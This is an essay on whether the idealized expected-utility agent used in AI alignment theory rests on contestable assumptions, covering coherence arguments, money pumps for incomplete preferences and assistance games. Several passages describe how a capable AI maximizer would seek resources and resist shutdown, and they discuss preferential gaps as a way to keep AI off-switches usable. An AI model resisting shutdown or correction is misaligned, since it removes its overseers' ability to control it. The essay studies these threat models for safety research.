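# Do idealized models of the rational agent in AI alignment theory rest on contestable assumptions about minds?

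## What is the idealized rational agent, and where does alignment theory use it?

AI alignment is the project of getting AI systems to reliably act in accordance with the values of one or more humans. Alignment researchers study current systems and try to foresee problems with far more capable ones.

Much of alignment theory takes its model of an agent from economics and statistics. The idealized rational agent has preferences that satisfy a few consistency conditions, called axioms, and it chooses the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Some decision theorists doubt that rationality requires all the axioms. Feminist philosophers and economists have long argued that models of this type leave out care, dependence and social position. Judging either criticism requires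 knowing what the model assumes, which is less than many people suppose, and how alignment researchers use it.

### The four axioms and the theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the standard version in 1944. Their agent compares lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one prize.

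Some notation helps. A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A. If A ≼ B and B ≼ A both hold, the agent is indifferent between them, written A ~ B. The expression {pA, (1−p)B} stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the axioms in this form:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The agent prefers one of the two or is indifferent. "I cannot compare them" is not an available answer.
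- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. Preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, then for some probability p, {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. Some mixture of the worse option and the better one is exactly as good as the option in the middle.
- Independence: if A ≼ B, then for any C and any p, {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}. Adding the same chance of the same third thing to both sides leaves their order alone.

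Transitivity is the least disputed of these. Its best-known defence is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent with intransitive preferences would accept, even though they leave it with something it likes less than what it had at the start. Continuity rules out any outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. Many people think death is such an outcome and that they would refuse any gamble that risked their life for ten dollars, but they will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. Independence looks harmless in the abstract, but many people's choices violate it in a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in the 1950s.

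Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that

A ≼ B exactly when EU(A) ≤ EU(B),

where the expected utility of a lottery L with outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on, at probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, is

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

An agent meets the axioms if and only if it chooses as if maximizing the average of some u. The proof doesn't require the agent to calculate anything or to store the values of u anywhere. The theorem also doesn't restrict what the agent wants, so an altruist and a miser can both meet the axioms.

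### Rosa's decision

An invented example shows where the numbers come from. Rosa looks after her father, who has dementia. A firm in another city offers her a job she has wanted for years, and she asks an AI assistant what to do.

In the best outcome, she takes the job and her father settles happily in a good care home near her new flat. In the worst outcome, she takes the job, the arrangements for him collapse, and he is seriously harmed. In between, she could turn the job down and keep caring for him herself, or take it and leave him in his own house with a hired carer. She prefers the first of these two options.

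Rosa can't yet use that ranking to decide what to do about risk. Any four numbers in the right order represent it equally well, so staying could have the value 0.61 or 0.99. To set the gaps between the numbers, the assistant gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then asks Rosa what chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the only alternative, would be exactly as good to her as staying. She says 70%, so staying has a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. She answers 60% to the same question about the job with a hired carer, so its utility is 0.6.

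Now suppose that the good care home has one place left, that her father has an even chance of getting it, and that Rosa must reply to the firm before she hears. To accept the job is to take a 50/50 gamble between the best outcome and the job with a hired carer. Its expected utility is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

This exceeds 0.7, so under the model Rosa should accept, even though she would stay if she knew she could get only the hired carer. The break-even point is a 25% chance of the place, since 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7.

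This comparison depends on the axioms. Continuity guarantees that the 70% and 60% probabilities exist. Since Rosa is indifferent between the job with a carer and a 60% chance of the best outcome, independence allows the assistant to swap one for the other inside the gamble. The gamble then gives her the best outcome half of the time and a 60% chance of it the other half, which comes to an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. Rosa is indifferent between staying and a 70% chance of the best outcome. An 80% chance is better than a 70% chance, so by transitivity she prefers the gamble to staying.

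The assistant had already assumed completeness implicitly when it took for granted that its question had an answer. Rosa might have said that the question made no sense to her, or that the figure lay between 50% and 90%. Staying would then have no single utility, and a gamble worth 0.8 would be neither clearly better nor clearly worse than staying.

The numbers have two limits that matter for what people later build on them. First, the scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives 3.8 for staying, 3.4 for the job with a carer and 4.2 for the gamble, without changing any choice. Ratios of utilities are therefore meaningless, but ratios of the gaps between them stay the same. On either scale, the gap between staying and the best outcome is three times the gap between the job with a carer and staying. Second, the numbers can't be compared across people. If Rosa's father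 could answer the assistant's questions, and his answers also gave her staying a utility of 0.7, nobody could conclude that it mattered equally to both of them, since one person's scale might run from torment to bliss and the other's from bad to slightly less bad. Rosa's own utility function can include her concern for her father, because the outcomes include what happens to him. But the assistant can't add his utilities to hers without a further assumption about how the two scales match.

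Real decisions seldom come with stated probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage addressed this by proving a related theorem in which the agent's preferences determine both a utility function and the probabilities that represent its beliefs. His agent chooses among acts whose results depend on the state of the world, which the agent cannot control.

### What alignment researchers use the model for

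Alignment researchers use the model to predict how advanced AI will behave, to infer what people value, and to state what AI ought to do. A person can accept one of these uses while rejecting the others.

One use of the idealized agent is to predict how AI systems will behave. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that alignment researchers have traditionally assumed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will comply with expected utility theory, even while granting that humans often do not. The usual support for this assumption is the coherence argument that an agent who violates the theory's axioms risks ending up worse off by its own standards. If the assumption holds, the fear of misaligned AI is simply the fear that a system has the wrong utility function. Researchers typically describe goal misgeneralization this way, as a mismatch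 between the utility function a system learned and the one its designers intended. The axioms are also used to evaluate existing models. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, turned all four into tests for language models and found that models which reason before they answer comply more often.

Developers have mainly used reinforcement learning from human feedback to infer what people value. A language model produces two responses to a prompt, and a person, or increasingly another model, marks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward function, a formula that scores any response, and then adjust the language model to produce responses with high scores. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward function but train on the same kind of comparison.

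Fitting a reward function to choices requires an assumption about how choices relate to values. People are erratic, so developers do not assume that the chosen response always has the higher utility. They commonly assume what researchers call Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a choice c grows exponentially with its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect maximization. With utilities of 0.7 for staying and 0.6 for the job with a carer, Rosa would choose to stay about 73% of the time at β = 10 and over 99% of the time at β = 50. A developer runs the formula backwards to find the utilities that make the observed choices most likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the model lets people make mistakes, but only random ones in maximizing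 a stable utility function.

Assistance games build the same inference into the relation between a person and an AI. The AI tries to maximize the person's utility function without knowing what it is, and learns it from what the person does. The idea goes back to work on "hidden-goal" problems and to the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a definition in which a human and an assistant act in a shared environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human's actions can depend on θ, because the assistant never observes it. Earlier experiments had about ten possible values of θ and goals such as collecting lemons in a small grid, whereas the environment in *AssistanceZero* has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values.

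In a toy version of this learning, the assistant starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that Rosa values staying at 0.7 and the job with a carer at 0.6, or the reverse. It then learns that last year she turned down a temporary posting that would have put a hired carer in her place. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 10, she would do that 73% of the time on the first hypothesis and 27% on the second, so the assistant now gives the first a probability of 73%. Observing more of her choices would sharpen the estimate. Because a wrong guess is exactly as bad for the assistant as for Rosa, it also has a reason to ask her before doing anything drastic.

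Recent work varies the set-up but keeps its core. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the two players interact over many rounds, and in each the assistant sees the human's action but not the preference behind it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human and the robot take turns, and both know in advance how likely each goal is. The same paper points out that what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's whole policy, meaning what the human would have done under every other goal. A wrong theory of how Rosa's values produce her choices would mislead the assistant no matter how many choices it saw. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes a version that models the person as a utility function plus random noise, and everyone in the game knows the statistics of both.

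All of these give the human a θ that the human observes and the AI does not. This fits Rosa rather badly, since she may be asking for advice partly because she has not worked out what she wants. A defender of the model could reply that her values may be settled and that she is unsure only about the facts, such as how good the carer is or how fast the illness will progress. She also need not be able to report θ, which only has to shape what she does. Still, the mathematics assumes that there is a fixed θ for the assistant to find.

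The prescriptive use often follows the inference so closely that readers can miss it. The assistant estimates Rosa's utility function, and the theory then says that the assistant should maximize it. That is a claim about what AI ought to do, and no amount of evidence about Rosa can establish it. In an assistance game, the designers make it true by definition when they give both players the same reward.

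Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the whole outlook preferentist, and divide it into four theses:

1. Human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximizing the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agency consists in maximizing expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system aligned with one person should act so as to maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
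4. An AI system aligned with several people should act so as to maximize the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences.

Thesis 1 is the basis for inferring values from choices. Thesis 2 covers the predictions about advanced AI and adds a recommendation to its designers, while theses 3 and 4 concern what an AI should do for people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present the four as a cluster of views rather than a single theory, and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two. They dispute all four and think AI systems should follow norms suited to the systems' social roles. Only thesis 4 requires comparing different people's scales. Aggregating Rosa's preferences with her father's depends on such a comparison, and the theorem does not supply it.

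### Three readings of a utility

People who agree on the mathematics can still disagree about what Rosa's 0.7 is. It can be only a summary of her choices, meaning that she would pick staying over any gamble between the best and worst outcomes that offered less than a 70% chance of the best. It can describe a state of mind that explains her choices, such as how desirable she judges staying to be. Or it can belong to a norm for how she should choose if she is to be rational, whatever she actually does. Economists have tended to favour the first interpretation and philosophers the second. The strength of the charge that the model hides assumptions about minds depends on the interpretation.

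If preferences merely summarize choices, the objection that the model rests on contestable assumptions about minds has little force. Rosa, for example, will either take the job or not. If preference is only choice, and some choice is unavoidable, then completeness holds automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Pointing out that people cannot always compare their options does not by itself contradict completeness in this sense. Observed behaviour could still refute transitivity and independence, but reflection on what minds are like could not.

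This safety limits how much the theory can guide action. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of a book by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, describes the view as leaving no gap between what an agent chooses and what the agent prefers, and allows that such a theory can guide action up to a point. It offers Rosa little guidance. If whatever she chooses is what she prefers, the theory can show that one choice fits badly with others she has made, but not that turning down the job would be a mistake.

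If utilities describe states of mind, completeness is the bold claim that Rosa has a judgement about every pair of options, however different they are. It is doubtful that anyone could say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. Many philosophers hold that rationality constrains only the judgements people have and does not require them to form others. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that a person could fill in the gaps without breaking the other rules.

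The philosophers Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the mental reading for economics as an explanatory science. Scientists normally accept that the things their best theories posit, such as electrons, are real unless they have independent reason to doubt the theory. The best theories of choice posit things that play the roles of preference and belief, so economists, they argue, should treat these as real, if simplified, mental states. On the functionalist view they draw on, something is a preference largely because of the part it plays in moving a person to act, and they do not mean that preferences are brain states. They acknowledge that the argument is only as good as the theories it rests on. Anyone who thinks that expected utility theory explains human choice poorly has the kind of independent reason for doubt that their argument allows.

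Their better evidence is a case from the economist Amartya Sen in which the choice between the readings changes what an observer ought to do.

A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices. The guest may be polite, want the host's approval, or have elaborate preferences about which apple to take in company, and we can't tell which from the choices alone. An assistant that watches Rosa has the same problem. She may have refused last year's posting out of love, duty, or fear of what her brothers would think, or because no decent carer was available. Her refusal fits all of these reasons, but each calls for different help now.

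The philosopher Johanna Thoma disagrees about the remedy. In *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* (2021), she argues that even people who want to explain choices by everyday beliefs and desires should read the preferences in decision-theoretic models as facts about choice, because reading them as mental states requires controversial assumptions about what causes a choice. On this view, one can talk about Rosa's love and duty without expecting the utility function to represent them.

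Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mental reading is preferable for describing people, but that normative uses of the theory cannot do without the reading in terms of choice. Rosa's example helps explain why. Her 0.7 came from her answers about lotteries, and averaging such numbers is legitimate because they were constructed from the axioms for that purpose. If 0.7 instead measured the strength of a feeling she had before anyone mentioned a lottery, the axioms would give her no obvious reason to average the strengths of her feelings, and anyone who told her to do so would need to give her another argument.

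Under these distinctions, the three uses depend on different kinds of claims. To predict an advanced AI's behavior, a researcher needs to assume only that its choices will fit some utility function. Whether they will is an open question, but objections about what minds are really like mostly don't bear on it. Inferring values requires more. A developer can fit a reward function just to summarize what raters clicked, but saying that the function captures what people care about is a claim about minds, and psychological evidence counts against it. The prescriptive use depends on norms, and evidence that people lack complete preferences does not by itself refute a norm. Given that evidence, though, someone defending the norm must show both that people ought to have complete preferences and that an AI ought to satisfy them.

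### How common the model is

The best count so far is in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which scored 94 papers on value alignment against thirteen questions. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described "values", 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used utility maximization, openly or implicitly, as part of the technical method. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% did not specify which group of people's values they addressed.

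These figures reflect how the papers were chosen. Smart and colleagues began with four highly cited papers, all closely tied to training from human feedback, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept the 94 that treated values as a central concern. Papers found this way will naturally be full of preferences and reward functions, and Smart and colleagues themselves call the 87% unsurprising because utility maximization is an inherent part of the method. The figures describe one large and influential body of work up to 2024. They are much weaker evidence about theorists who use the model to predict advanced AI, and they don't cover what alignment researchers have written since.

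The scoring was also more reliable on some questions than on others. Two annotators read each paper, and Smart and colleagues put their overall agreement at around 85%, but the raw figures they list for each question average about 70%. The annotators agreed fairly often on the headline questions, with 84% agreement on utility maximization, 86% on preferences versus principles, and 75% on whether a paper defined values. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, 53% on whether its account of values is "thin" or "thick" (bare, or rich in social context), and 54% on whether it recognizes one basic value or many. The reported finding that 53% of the papers treat values as static therefore deserves little weight.

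Smart and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than their counts allow. They argue that adopting preference optimization necessarily commits a person to the belief that values are individual, rational, static and reducible to a single utility function. That follows if the reward function is supposed to represent what people value, but not if an engineer treats it as a summary of raters' choices and makes no claim about what produced them. Since four papers in five do not define values, readers often cannot tell which of these two interpretations an author intended.

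## Must a capable mind maximize expected utility?

Researchers who use the idealized agent to predict advanced AI need a reason to expect that AI will resemble it. The usual reason is that competence will produce the resemblance, whether or not anyone designs it in. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2007, in a paper on self-improving AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, later developed the argument. In outline:

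1. Unless an agent acts as an expected-utility maximizer would, it is liable to follow a strategy that is worse, by its own lights, than another one open to it.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow such strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as expected-utility maximizers would.

Writers on AI risk usually also expect a maximizer to gather resources and resist shutdown, because money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal.

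Since the conclusion concerns only behaviour, a critic has to show that an agent loses little or nothing by breaking the axioms, or that the loss is too small to shape advanced systems.

### A money pump for incomplete preferences

Most of the dispute is about completeness. Suppose Rosa cannot answer the assistant's question about probabilities. She doesn't prefer either the job or staying with her father, and she isn't indifferent between them.

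Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, offers a test to distinguish this state from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may stay torn even if a dollar is added to the egg. Rosa is like the second person, because raising or lowering the salary by 1,000 dollars would not settle her choice. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, mentions a similar case from Jean-Paul Sartre, a choice between caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country.

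The test also qualifies the idea that completeness is automatic if preference is only choice. Although Rosa will always choose something, her choices among slightly better and slightly worse versions of the same options can still reveal that her preferences are incomplete.

Now suppose Rosa holds the job offer at full salary, and the firm tells her that if she gives it up to stay with her father, it will offer her the same job again at 1,000 dollars less. She has no preference between the full-salary job and staying, so she may give up the job. She also has no preference between staying and the lower-paid job, so she may then accept the second offer. If she does both, she ends up with the job she started with, minus 1,000 dollars. Because she knew about both offers from the start, we can't blame the loss on her ignorance instead of her preferences.

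If she settles each offer by tossing a coin, she keeps the full salary half the time, stays with her father a quarter of the time, and loses the 1,000 dollars a quarter of the time. So the gap allows the loss but doesn't require it. Gustafsson calls a pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step, and this one is not forcing. It is also an unreliable way to make money, since the exploiter often ends up only swapping one thing for another.

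### Which theorem does the argument rely on?

Writers on AI often say that "coherence theorems" prove the first premise. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none of them proves it.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem link their axioms to expected utility, but neither is about losses or exploitation. Dutch book theorems do concern guaranteed losses from sets of bets, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The closest candidate is the complete class theorem, under which a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero probability. This theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't be a reason to have them. Omohundro overlooked completeness in his own derivation.

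Without a theorem, the first premise depends on money pumps, which require assumptions about how an agent handles a series of choices. Thornley rejects one of these assumptions. An agent could adopt a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, Rosa may still give up the full-salary job to stay with her father, but she will then refuse the lower-paid job. Refusing leaves her no worse off by her own preferences, because she never preferred the lower-paid job to staying.

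Doubts about completeness also weaken the case for the other three axioms. Gustafsson's book contains the most careful money-pump arguments available for all four axioms, and its arguments for transitivity and continuity rely on completeness. Gustafsson can defend a weak version of independence without completeness, but not the stronger version that expected utility theory needs.

### A pump that exploits caution

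Gustafsson argues that Rosa's first swap was already a mistake, because giving up the job for staying gets her nothing she prefers and opens the way to a worse version of what she had. A cautious Rosa therefore keeps the job, and the simple pump fails. Gustafsson instead rests the case for completeness on a longer series of choices in which caution itself costs her money.

Rosa again starts with the full-salary job, and she keeps it if she refuses every offer:

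| Stage | If she accepts, she ends with | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the job at 1,000 less | she goes to stage 2 |
| 2 | the job at 2,000 less | she goes to stage 3 |
| 3 | staying with her father | she goes to stage 4 |
| 4 | staying, after paying the firm a fee of 1,000 | she keeps the full-salary job |

Rosa knows all this in advance, so she reasons back from the end. At stage 4 she would have no preference between paying the fee to stay and keeping the job, so she might do either. At stage 3, refusing could therefore lead to her paying the fee to stay, which is worse than staying without a fee, and could not get her anything she prefers to staying. If she is cautious, she would accept. At stage 2 she expects that refusing will lead to staying. She has no preference between that and the job at 2,000 dollars less, so again she might do either. At stage 1, refusing could leave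 her with the job at 2,000 dollars less and could not get her anything she prefers to the job at 1,000 dollars less. If she is cautious, she would accept here too, giving up 1,000 dollars that she could have kept by refusing four times.

This pump is forcing, and Gustafsson concludes that preferences that lead a careful person into it are irrational. The argument needs several other principles. One is that gaps are symmetrical, so if Rosa is still torn when the job is made slightly worse, she would also still be torn if staying were made slightly worse in some way. The most important, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still come of it. At stage 4, Rosa has already turned down the chance to stay without a fee, and by this principle that refusal should not affect what she does now.

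Gustafsson also argues that completeness does not require an agent to store a ranking of every possible pair of options, which nobody could do. On this view, an agent has a preference between two options if it is disposed to rank them when it compares them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. Completeness then requires only a procedure that always produces a ranking. But Rosa has compared her two options carefully, and her procedure has not produced a ranking.

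### A rule that keeps the gaps

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turned Thornley's policy into a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, and proved what an agent following it can do. The agent discards any plan still open to it that is worse than another open plan or worse than an acceptable plan it passed up earlier. It may follow any plan that remains.

Three of the five possible results in the four-stage series are worse versions of another available result: the new job at 1,000 less, the new job at 2,000 less, and staying with a fee. That leaves staying and the new job at full salary. Rosa refuses the first two offers. If she also refuses at stage 3, she will not pay a fee at stage 4 for what she has just declined for free, so she keeps her current job. She loses nothing whether she accepts or refuses at stage 3, and the gap between staying and the full-salary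 job remains.

Petersen distinguishes agents that are forced to lose from agents that merely might lose. When outcomes are certain, even an agent that never looks ahead can avoid forced losses, as long as its preferences never run in a circle that includes a strict preference. Rosa's gap alone therefore does not force her to lose in Gustafsson's series, but the gap combined with her caution does. Preventing losses that an agent merely might incur takes more, and Petersen's rule does this. The proofs cover agents that re-plan at every step and agents that reason backwards from the end, and Petersen extends both results to decisions that involve chance.

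Before Petersen published a rule of this type, Gustafsson considered one that has an agent stick to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. Gustafsson grants that the four-stage pump would fail if rationality required this, but denies that it does. Rosa ruled out staying with a fee only because she could have stayed without one, and at stage 4 she no longer can. She doesn't prefer the job to paying the fee, so paying doesn't seem irrational.

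This is a good reply to someone who thinks rationality obliges Rosa to honour her earlier refusals, but it is a weak basis for forecasting what machines will do, because it doesn't show why capable systems would drop the rule. Following the rule saves them from losses and never requires them to act against a preference. It does require a record of what they have turned down. A system that loses this record between sessions could again suffer losses, though they would not be inevitable.

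The rule also means that once Rosa has given up the full-salary job to stay, she will refuse the lower-paid job every time, just as if she preferred staying to it. Over a long life of such refusals, her choices might come to match those of someone with complete preferences. Petersen responds with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could as easily have gone to the water, and its preferences have not changed. The harder case is an agent that meets options it never imagined when it made its plans. Petersen proves that if no new options turn up, none of the gaps in the agent's preferences close, and if new ones do, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far its preferences can move towards completeness.

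Thornley proposes training AI systems to have preferential gaps between early and late shutdown, so that they leave their off switches alone. An AI with complete preferences will do this only if it is exactly indifferent between the two, because any small advantage to one would give it a reason to resist the switch or press it. An AI with a preferential gap would still have no preference if one option were slightly improved. The proposal would be of little use if AI systems inevitably lost these gaps as they became more competent.

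### What a gap can still cost

On alignment research forums, John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued against Thornley's objection, saying that agents with gaps in their preferences do follow dominated strategies. A related reply is that an agent able to influence its own future decisions should fill in its gaps because it would do better on average.

An example from Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, makes the reply easier to assess, although Lederman uses it for a different purpose. A consumer likes having more apples and more oranges, but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Offered four apples for two oranges, the consumer neither prefers the swap nor prefers to keep things as they are. The same is true of four oranges for two apples. Now let a fair coin decide which swap takes place. The average result is a gain of one apple and one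 orange:

½ · (4, −2) + ½ · (−2, 4) = (1, 1)

The consumer certainly prefers one more of each to nothing. Someone who fixed an exchange rate in advance, say one for one, would accept both swaps and get this average gain, which someone without a fixed rate may miss.

But the consumer will never take home one apple and one orange. The toss will result in one of two swaps, and the consumer prefers neither to what they already have. Lederman generalizes this into a principle called Negative Dominance, under which an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. For agents with complete preferences, this follows from a widely accepted dominance principle. Lederman proves that, given some other natural assumptions, Negative Dominance contradicts independence for agents whose preferences are incomplete enough.

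So someone who defends incomplete preferences has to give up something else that looks attractive. Lederman gives up full independence, and shows that a weakened form of it is consistent with incomplete preferences and Negative Dominance. A defender of completeness can accept the same proof and treat the conflict as evidence against incomplete preferences. The proof doesn't settle which response is right, but it does show that one can't simply drop completeness and keep the rest of expected utility theory.

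Keeping the gap also loses the consumer less than the single bet suggests. Suppose the consumer can take the bet a hundred times and judges the hundred tosses as a package. The chance of finishing with more apples and more oranges is then about 99.9%. The consumer strictly prefers many of the possible results to the present holdings, so accepting the package is consistent with Negative Dominance. An agent with gaps that evaluates long-run policies can get most of the gains that an exchange rate would bring.

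Another forum reply is that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, one could build an equally capable agent without them, and that the second would often be simpler. This may be true, but it supports a prediction only if training favours the simpler agent, and decision theory can't show that it does. Petersen's proofs are similarly limited, since they show that capable agents with gaps are possible but not how often training would produce them.

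### Is coherence worth the trouble?

The second premise of the coherence argument is that advanced AI will avoid self-defeating strategies. The reasoning is that developers will put enormous effort into making systems competent, and that being exploitable is a form of incompetence. The philosopher Adam Bales accepts that this effort creates some pressure towards coherence but doubts that it would make systems fully coherent.

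Competition hasn't eliminated circular preferences in institutions. Company boards operate under strong commercial pressure, and many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if no member's own preferences are circular. Suppose one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, by two votes to one each time. In theory, anyone could repeatedly take money from the board by charging it for each switch to a plan it prefers. Boards keep voting, presumably because this seldom happens or because voting has other advantages.

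On the benefit side, Bales points out that a flaw in someone's preferences does harm only if another party knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the means. The firm can run the simple pump on Rosa only if it knows that a 1,000-dollar cut would leave her torn. Perfect coherence would also not protect an AI from the usual ways people take advantage of one another, such as lies, threats and superior information. A fraudster could still feed false data to an AI that satisfied all four axioms.

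Making an agent coherent has several drawbacks. Effort spent removing inconsistencies can't go to other tasks, such as understanding financial markets. Exact maximization is computationally intractable for an agent that represents the world in fine detail, so real systems could only approximate it. An agent may also have reason not to want a coherent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a coherent successor must drop one of these preferences. A successor that prefers A to C might pay to exchange C for A, which the original agent would see as paying to make things worse.

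Continuity is a special problem for money-pump arguments because violating it never leads to a guaranteed loss. Consider an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance of some catastrophe, however small. Gustafsson finds this close enough to exploitation to count against the agent's preferences, but concedes that the principle involved may be less compelling than the one behind ordinary money pumps. Bales sees no strong reason to expect an AI to avoid such preferences. An AI that placed infinite weight on preventing some form of suffering might behave this way.

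Bales settles on a weaker claim, that competitive pressure will push AI systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximizers, mostly in situations that they often meet and where inconsistency does them serious harm. This seems about right. Reasoning alone could settle a claim about all sufficiently advanced minds, but finding out how strong this pressure is requires measurement, which researchers have begun to do by testing language models against the expected-utility axioms.

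### Any behaviour maximizes something

Even if the coherence argument succeeded, we might learn nothing from it about how an AI would behave. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that any behaviour maximizes expected utility for some utility function, if the function may range over complete histories of the world. For example, a creature that lies on the ground and twitches is a perfect maximizer of the function that assigns 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. The creature is harmless, so the fact that an AI maximizes expected utility can't by itself be a reason to fear it.

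The same trick can explain the behaviour of apparent money-pump victims. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent's preferences need not be circular, since it may like bananas best at noon, carrots at one o'clock and apples at two. Similarly, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not been exploited if they wanted to spend some time there. Grace (2021) uses this example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* when setting out Shah's argument.

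Grace agrees with Shah that coherence rules out no behaviour, but thinks people are wrong to conclude that it leaves every behaviour equally likely. An agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs as well as on what it does. Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we should expect the second to move once the argument is over.

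Grace gives the example of an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, then takes a 1-dollar discount for going only in the evening. The user now pays 6 dollars for less than the original 5 dollars would have bought. One can invent a utility function that this sequence maximizes, such as one that rewards agreeing to things. But if the assistant is actually trying to get its user a good membership and save money, and it weighs those goals inconsistently, it has a reason to correct itself. Its makers also have a reason to correct it, and customers have a reason to replace it if they can buy a better one.

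According to Grace, such corrections usually leave an agent with a more consistent version of what it already wanted. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is likely to settle on about twelve, and very unlikely to start wanting something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. It also becomes better at getting what it wants, because it stops working against itself. Coherence therefore creates pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, which consistently makes certain outcomes more likely. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans still make the choices Allais described after hundreds of thousands of years.

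Grace's reply works well for the gym membership because the assistant wastes money by its own standards, but it works less well for preferential gaps. If Rosa follows Petersen's rule, she wastes nothing, and no salesperson can lead her in a circle. She may miss an average gain like the one in the apples-and-oranges bet, which gives her some reason to settle on an exchange rate between her father's care and her career. But she might also have reasons not to, if she thinks no rate would be true to either. So the pressure Grace describes should be strong against circular preferences and much weaker against merely incomplete ones.

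### How much of the case for dangerous AI needs the model?

If the coherence argument fails, so does the claim that any sufficiently capable AI will become an expected-utility maximizer, however people train it. Results that assume complete preferences, including some about how hard it is to make an AI accept shutdown, would no longer apply to every capable system. Designers would have more options, because an AI that has incomplete preferences, or that follows rules about its own conduct, need not become a maximizer as it grows more capable.

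Much of the case for danger still holds if an AI's preferences are incomplete. An AI that can't rank curing malaria against curing tuberculosis, even as equally good, violates completeness. It would still rather have ten laboratories than one for either purpose, and it can't achieve either if someone switches it off. The usual reasons to expect an AI to seek resources and resist shutdown depend on its pursuing goals competently over a long period, not on its ranking every pair of outcomes.

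Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is very sceptical of inferring how a real system will behave from abstract arguments about coherence. Carlsmith remarks that someone who wants to succeed in life would usually do better to take a class in public speaking than to remove inconsistencies from their preferences. But Carlsmith still sees a danger in what people will want from AI systems. They will want systems that work persistently towards results in the world, such as making a lot of money over ten years, and that also obey the law and accept correction. Breaking the law would sometimes make more money, so pursuing the goal can conflict with these limits.

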